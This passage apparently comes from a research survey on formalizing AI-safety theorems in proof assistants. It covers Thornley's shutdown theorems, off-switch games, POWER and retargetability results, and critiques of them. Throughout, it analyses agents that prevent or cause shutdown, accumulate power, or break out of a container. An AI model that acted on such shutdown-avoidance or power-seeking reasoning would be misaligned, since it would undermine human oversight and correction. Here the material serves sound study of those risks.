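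| Holtman | R_N-agent continuing from the present state | named reward functions, policies for changing goals |
| Hudson | same base action, update rejected | the same, plus update signals and a stronger definition of "corrigible" |

Libraries already have the conditional probabilities, finite sums and histories that these definitions use. MDPLib, for example, has a type for histories. Holtman and Hudson need no causal model beyond the transition probabilities, because they change the reward function or the action rather than the button press.

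### Preferences instead of rewards

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents would interfere with a shutdown button, without assuming that they have rewards or maximize expected utility. The agent has only preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, that is, sequences of states and actions. In certain states it can choose Prevent, Leave or Cause. A press then has probability f, g or h respectively, with f < g < h, and the choice has no other effect on what follows. The First Theorem has six conditions:

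- Option Set Independence: the preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent evaluates an action by predicting what it would choose at the next step.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: trajectories that differ only in these three choices are equally good.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference.
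- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Better Chances: for p > q, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

If all six conditions hold, the agent reliably chooses Prevent when it prefers what it expects without a button press to what it expects with one, and Cause when it has the reverse preference. The proof mostly applies Better Chances, since Prevent shifts probability towards the outcome without a press.

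The fourth condition needs rewording. Thornley defines the parts of a lottery as consisting of trajectories to which the lottery gives positive probability, but the proof moves probability from trajectories that contain Prevent to trajectories that contain Leave, which had probability 0. The proof works if the condition is instead that replacing X with an equally good Y inside any mixture gives an equally good mixture.

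The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness says that of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything better than X is also better than Y, and anything worse than X is also worse than Y. For example, an agent may discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short or a long run, and prefer more facts when the runs are the same length. It can then lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, and so has a reason to influence the button.

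The Third Theorem implies that patient agents will give up something now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, so it would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown at step 2 if it could then discover the 101.

These theorems don't apply to agents with a compensating term because, as Thornley notes, such agents violate Option Set Independence. How much they value the button being pressed depends on what they could have had otherwise. Thornley finds this approach promising but points to the flaws that Soares and colleagues identified.

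These theorems need much less from a library than the others in this section. They need only finite probability distributions, mixtures of them, and a relation that holds when one lottery is at least as good as another. They don't need expected rewards, discounting, conditional probabilities or causal models. Both libraries have the distributions and a way to mix them, and the Archive of Formal Proofs has an entry on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, which concerns preferences over lotteries. The main decision is how to define the preference relation, which should take the set of available lotteries as a third argument. A relation between just two lotteries would be simpler, but it would build Option Set Independence into the definition, so the formalizer could not describe an agent with a compensating term.

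## What the cases share, and what formalizing them would cost

Thornley's theorems on shutdown share almost no mathematics with Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetable decision-makers, but a formalizer could start on either today because neither needs an MDP. In the table, an x means a theorem's statement needs the definition. "Actions" is the proposition on which actions are probably optimal, "Average" is the theorem on average reward, and "Button" is the compensating term of Soares and colleagues. "New goals" covers Holtman's and Hudson's agents whose goals can change, and "Lotteries" covers Thornley's three theorems.

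| Definition | Retargeting | POWER | Actions | Average | Off-switch | Hidden information | Button | New goals | Lotteries | Isabelle | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, finite counts | x | x | x | x | | | | | | present | present |
| "Holds for most" | | x | x | x | | | | | | absent | absent |
| Measures on real vectors, integrals | | x | x | x | x | | | | | present | present |
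| Finite distributions | | x | x | x | | x | x | x | x | present | present |
| Finite MDPs and policies | | x | x | x | | | | x | | present | only outside Mathlib |
| Visit distribution functions | | x | x | x | | | | | | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Non-domination, copies | | x | x | x | | | | | | absent | absent |
| POWER | | x | x | | | | | | | absent | absent |
| Optimal policies for varying rewards | | | x | | | | | x | | unsuitable | unsuitable |
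| Limits at discount rates 0 and 1 | | x | x | | | | | | | absent | absent |
| Recurrent state distributions | | | | x | | | | | | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Average-optimal policies | | | | x | | | | | | absent | absent |
| Human's policy, incentive to wait | | | | | x | | | | | absent | absent |
| Signals and joint strategies | | | | | | x | | | | absent | absent |
| Compensating term | | | | | | | x | | | absent | absent |
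| Causal model | | | | | | | repair only | | | absent | absent |
| Policies for changing goals | | | | | | | | x | | absent | absent |
| Preferences that depend on the options | | | | | | | | | x | unsuitable | unsuitable |

Five of the nine columns need no MDP. The results on POWER and on optimal actions need finite discounted MDPs, and only one theorem needs average reward. Only the counterfactual repair of the compensating term uses a causal model, so the published theorem does not need one. Nayebi's multi-round theorem has no column because its definitions need repair first.

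The three power theorems that involve MDPs share seven rows, so formalizing one provides most of the definitions for the other two. The shutdown results share little except finite probability, and each needs its own definitions. An item marked "absent" often needs only a few lines, as "holds for most" does. The proofs are harder, such as the one that joins two policies.

Many of the faults described in earlier sections occur in cases that the printed text does not address, such as a discount rate of 0 or 1, an empty set of alternatives, or a button press that is certain to happen.

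### The nearest machine-checked work

Eight searches of arXiv and the web in late 2026 found no Lean, Isabelle or Coq version of the theorems on power-seeking, the off-switch game or utility indifference. The searches did not cover GitHub or the Archive of Formal Proofs directly, so a version may exist without a published paper about it. Three related projects show how close existing work comes.

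*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem in Lean. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. The paper adds Lean definitions of "aligned" preferences and presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. But the utility theorem applies equally to an agent with terrible preferences, so any guarantee about alignment depends on the added definitions.

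*Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (Pfaffelhuber, 2026) analyzes an MDP. A player flips n coins, sets aside at least one that shows heads, and flips the rest again. The player wins when no coins remain and loses if a round shows no heads. If each coin lands heads with probability above ½, the best strategy is to set aside one head at a time, unless every remaining coin shows heads, in which case the player sets them all aside and wins.

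None of the seven shared definitions in the Lean version defines an MDP or a policy. The Lean version defines the best winning probability by its Bellman equation, so the strategy's optimality becomes an equation between two sequences of numbers. Pfaffelhuber tells readers to check that the recursion is implemented correctly. They must also accept that the recursion gives the highest winning probability of any policy, which is itself a theorem about MDPs. A formalization of POWER that started from the Bellman equation would have the same gap unless someone proved that the equation gives the best value any policy can achieve.

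The work on game-playing programs by Duclaux and colleagues is the closest in subject and by far the largest. It also corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. If the program can search through sufficiently long proofs, it defects against everyone, including a program that always cooperates, with which Critch and colleagues had stated it would cooperate. Once the program defects, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true because its first half is false. Finding a proof of the statement therefore makes it true, and Löb's theorem implies that such a statement has a proof.

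### What AI systems write and what people still check

In November 2025, Zhang wrote that a language model could not have completed his reinforcement learning project alone or with little help. He had found the models useful as a tutor, as a search engine for Mathlib lemmas and for proving very small lemmas. He also pointed out that the AI agent Gauss had formalized the prime number theorem from an 83-page plan written by humans. Parts of that plan were detailed enough to state that a positive number equals its absolute value.

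This answer is out of date for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues report that agents built on Claude models wrote most of their 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements.

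There is less evidence that AI systems can be trusted with definitions. *Beyond Compilation* showed that many of their translations compile without being faithful. For *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems in one run without human help. Ordinary prompting then produced the Lean code, but researchers had to revise it to make it legible and reusable. Legibility matters more for the power theorems than for most theorems, because a reader has to judge whether the definitions match the concepts they are named after.

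A paper can also describe its results as machine-checked when important parts are assumptions:

- *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) adds standard results as axioms where Mathlib lacks them or where using Mathlib's version would take substantial work. Lean checks only the reasoning that connects them.
- *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) has no added axioms and no unfinished proofs, but some of its statistical content enters as hypotheses. Its index marks where this happens and lists examples showing that hypotheses can be satisfied.
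- *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers only part of the paper. An accompanying file lists every formal statement and records what remains unchecked.

All three papers state these limits. Lean's "#print axioms" command would list the axioms added in the first paper but not the hypotheses in the second, because hypotheses are part of the theorem. A version of the off-switch theorem that took "waiting is best" as a hypothesis would pass every automatic check.

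An incident on the forum LessWrong suggests a good safeguard, which is to have two people formalize the same statement independently. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presents an AI-written Lean proof of a conjecture from the mathematical study of idealized agents. A commenter thought it plausible that the AI had proved something other than the intended statement. The commenter had already formalized the conjecture without AI, and a small amount of extra code turned the AI's proof into a proof of that version too. A mistake is less likely to appear in two independent versions than in one. For a dozen definitions about power, writing a second version would take little work compared with the proofs.

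*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that as AI-written arguments become harder for experts to follow, people should focus on checking that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. A formalizer can make this easier by keeping what people must read short. Pfaffelhuber put the seven definitions and sixteen theorem statements in two short files, and a tool called the comparator confirms that the proofs establish exactly those statements and use no extra axioms. Duclaux and colleagues reduced what a reader must trust to ten definitions and an existing logic library. The proposition on POWER would need about a dozen definitions.

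### An order of work and its cost

No one appears to have published a plan for formalizing these theorems. The order below is an inference from the table, and the line counts are guesses based on the projects described here.

| Step | Contents | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retargetability, the repaired counting lemma, the original off-switch theorem | 300–500 |
| 2 | Compensating term, Thornley's theorems, hidden information without the comparison of signals | 1,000–2,000 |
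| 3 | Finite MDPs, visit distribution functions, transfer between discount rates, joining policies | 2,000–4,000 |
| 4 | POWER, then optimal actions | 2,000–3,000 |
| 5 | Average reward | 1,000–2,000 |
| 6 | Changing goals, many rounds | unknown until someone repairs the definitions |

The first two steps don't depend on the later ones, so different people could do them in any order. The third step should include the On/Off machine as a test, since a wrong definition of value would invalidate everything after it. Average reward comes after optimal actions because its joining lemma uses optimal values at discount rates below 1.

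Isabelle would save work in the third step because it already has the uniqueness theorem for the Bellman equation. Lean still seems the better choice for the whole project, because the missing proof for finite MDPs is short and all the AI-written formalizations described above are in Lean.

The first five steps total 6,300 to 11,500 lines. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean, and the project took about 10,000 lines and three months of part-time work. Pfaffelhuber needed about 3,700 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them in a long conversation in which Pfaffelhuber chose each next result and reviewed every edit.

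The figures from Duclaux and colleagues show why line counts are a poor guide to time. The project has commits on 23 days, with the work divided roughly as follows:

| Part of the project | Days with commits | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system, and main results that assume one hypothesis | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof of that hypothesis | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for pairs of programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information | 2 | 14,000 |
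| Reading guide, renaming and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

The project produced 19,200 lines per day while proving the hypothesis and 1,200 while preparing the code for readers. The first five steps above would take less than a day at the faster rate, but they involve much more choosing and checking of definitions than the proving did, and people do that work at human speed. Two or three months seems a reasonable guess for one person who knows both Lean and the subject and has current AI agents, with most of that time spent on statements, tests and review.

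Proving one hypothesis takes up 60% of those 159,000 lines. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a formal system can verify its own proofs with effort proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which was still enough. They first proved the main results with the hypothesis as an explicit assumption and removed it later. The same approach would suit the comparison of signals in the off-switch game with hidden information, which depends on a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. A formalizer could assume that theorem explicitly and leave its proof to someone else.

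### Do the theorems matter?

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post introducing the power theorems. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems describe an agent that maximizes its reward function. In practice, developers use rewards to shape a system during training, and the trained system may not be trying to maximize reward. A machine-checked proof would not affect this objection, since Turner already accepts the mathematics.

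In his note, Turner points to his retargetability paper with Tadepalli, which does not assume optimal behaviour, as more realistic. So the power theorem that would take the least work to formalize is also the one he considers more relevant. Its weak point is the hypothesis that trained systems are retargetable, which is largely an empirical question.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to using the power theorems to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Such arguments need the premise that many agents would pursue some goal so far that success would disempower humanity. The theorems support a different claim, that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which might include helping people or saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend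 to accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad finds little argument for the step from their theorems to that conjecture.

A second objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but can never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. In the eight-state environment, a Dreamland of three states would be enough for this if the agent could also stay in each of them.

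Thorstad argues that defenders can reply in two ways, each with a drawback. They can accept the result, but then a simple change to the environment removes the threat. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, but then counting states reveals little about what the agent will do.

The retargetability theorem makes the second reply precise, because it counts only rearrangements inside a chosen set of reward functions. Suppose an agent must end up in Left, Right or one of three Dreamland states, and the set contains only reward functions that treat the Dreamland states alike. If each Dreamland state has reward 10, Left has 5 and Right has 0, the only rearrangement that stays in the set swaps the rewards of Left and Right. Dreamland is best either way, so the theorem's hypothesis fails. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to go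 elsewhere, which supports the critic on this point.

The third objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but it doesn't follow that the original person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder would increase the number of bad rearrangements without making bad behaviour much more likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the power theorems, agrees that they describe tendencies across possible goals and are "not facts about any fixed agent". It replies that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible.

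An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although the real question is what happens given the choices designers will make. It also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which the arguments assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning that leaves out most of what is known about sophisticated cognition.

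Formal statements would help critics too. Thorstad restates the results and infers that in the eight-state environment, for most reward functions and at every discount rate, going left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down. An independent check found that this inference is false. The counterexample uses the eight reward functions that give −1 to one state and 0 to the rest, with a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

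- If Off has the −1, going left is optimal and shutting down is not.
- If the left junction or Left has it, shutting down is optimal and going left is not, because every route on the left passes through both states.
- In the other five cases, both are optimal.

Shutdown therefore wins two to one. Lean would have rejected the inference because the hypothesis about copies fails. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the original argument uses the corollary on average reward. None of the three objections depends on the mistake.

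The shutdown theorems face similar objections. Hudson notes that the off-switch result assumes a robot already trying to maximize the human's utility, and that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the existing theorems and arguments need substantial further assumptions to support concerns about existential risk. It adds that some proposed solutions greatly reduce a system's performance.

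In a discussion titled *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a commenter objects that nobody can prove such a hypothesis about the world. The commenter says researchers can only build simple models in which agents with different goals seek similar means, then ask how sensitive the results are and how relevant the models are to reality, but expects the effect to be robust and relevant. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but proves that no notion of power based on this idea can rank all of an agent's options. The idea therefore predicts behaviour best where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

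Formalization can help show how sensitive a theorem is to its assumptions, though a proof assistant can't be used to determine whether the theorem is relevant. When Garber and colleagues changed one assumption of the off-switch game, that the human knows everything the robot knows, the conclusion changed too. With shared definitions in a library, others could vary an assumption and immediately see which proofs fail.

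Writing out assumptions can also show how much a theorem depends on them. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, and sketches a theorem that people following this plan will never create a dangerously capable system. The theorem assumes that they will first test a less capable AI that can still break out of its inner container. It also assumes that this AI will break out and press the shutdown button at once, and that people will then stop building stronger systems. The conclusion follows from these assumptions in a few lines. The paper says that making such strong assumptions explicit "should be instructive", and here doing so shows that the conclusion depends almost entirely on how the AI and its developers behave.

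The case for formalizing is therefore stronger for some theorems than others. The errors in the paper by Turner and colleagues were in supporting lemmas, and the main results survived, so a checked version would probably change few minds about power-seeking. In the other two cases, the definitions themselves were wrong. Hudson's definition of corrigibility counted a goal of disabling the shutdown button as corrigible, and Nayebi's original definition of a working off switch counted a broken switch as working. Developers might rely on results like these when building a system, so errors in them could do more harm. Writing the definitions in Lean and testing them on small examples could expose such errors before anyone attempts a proof.
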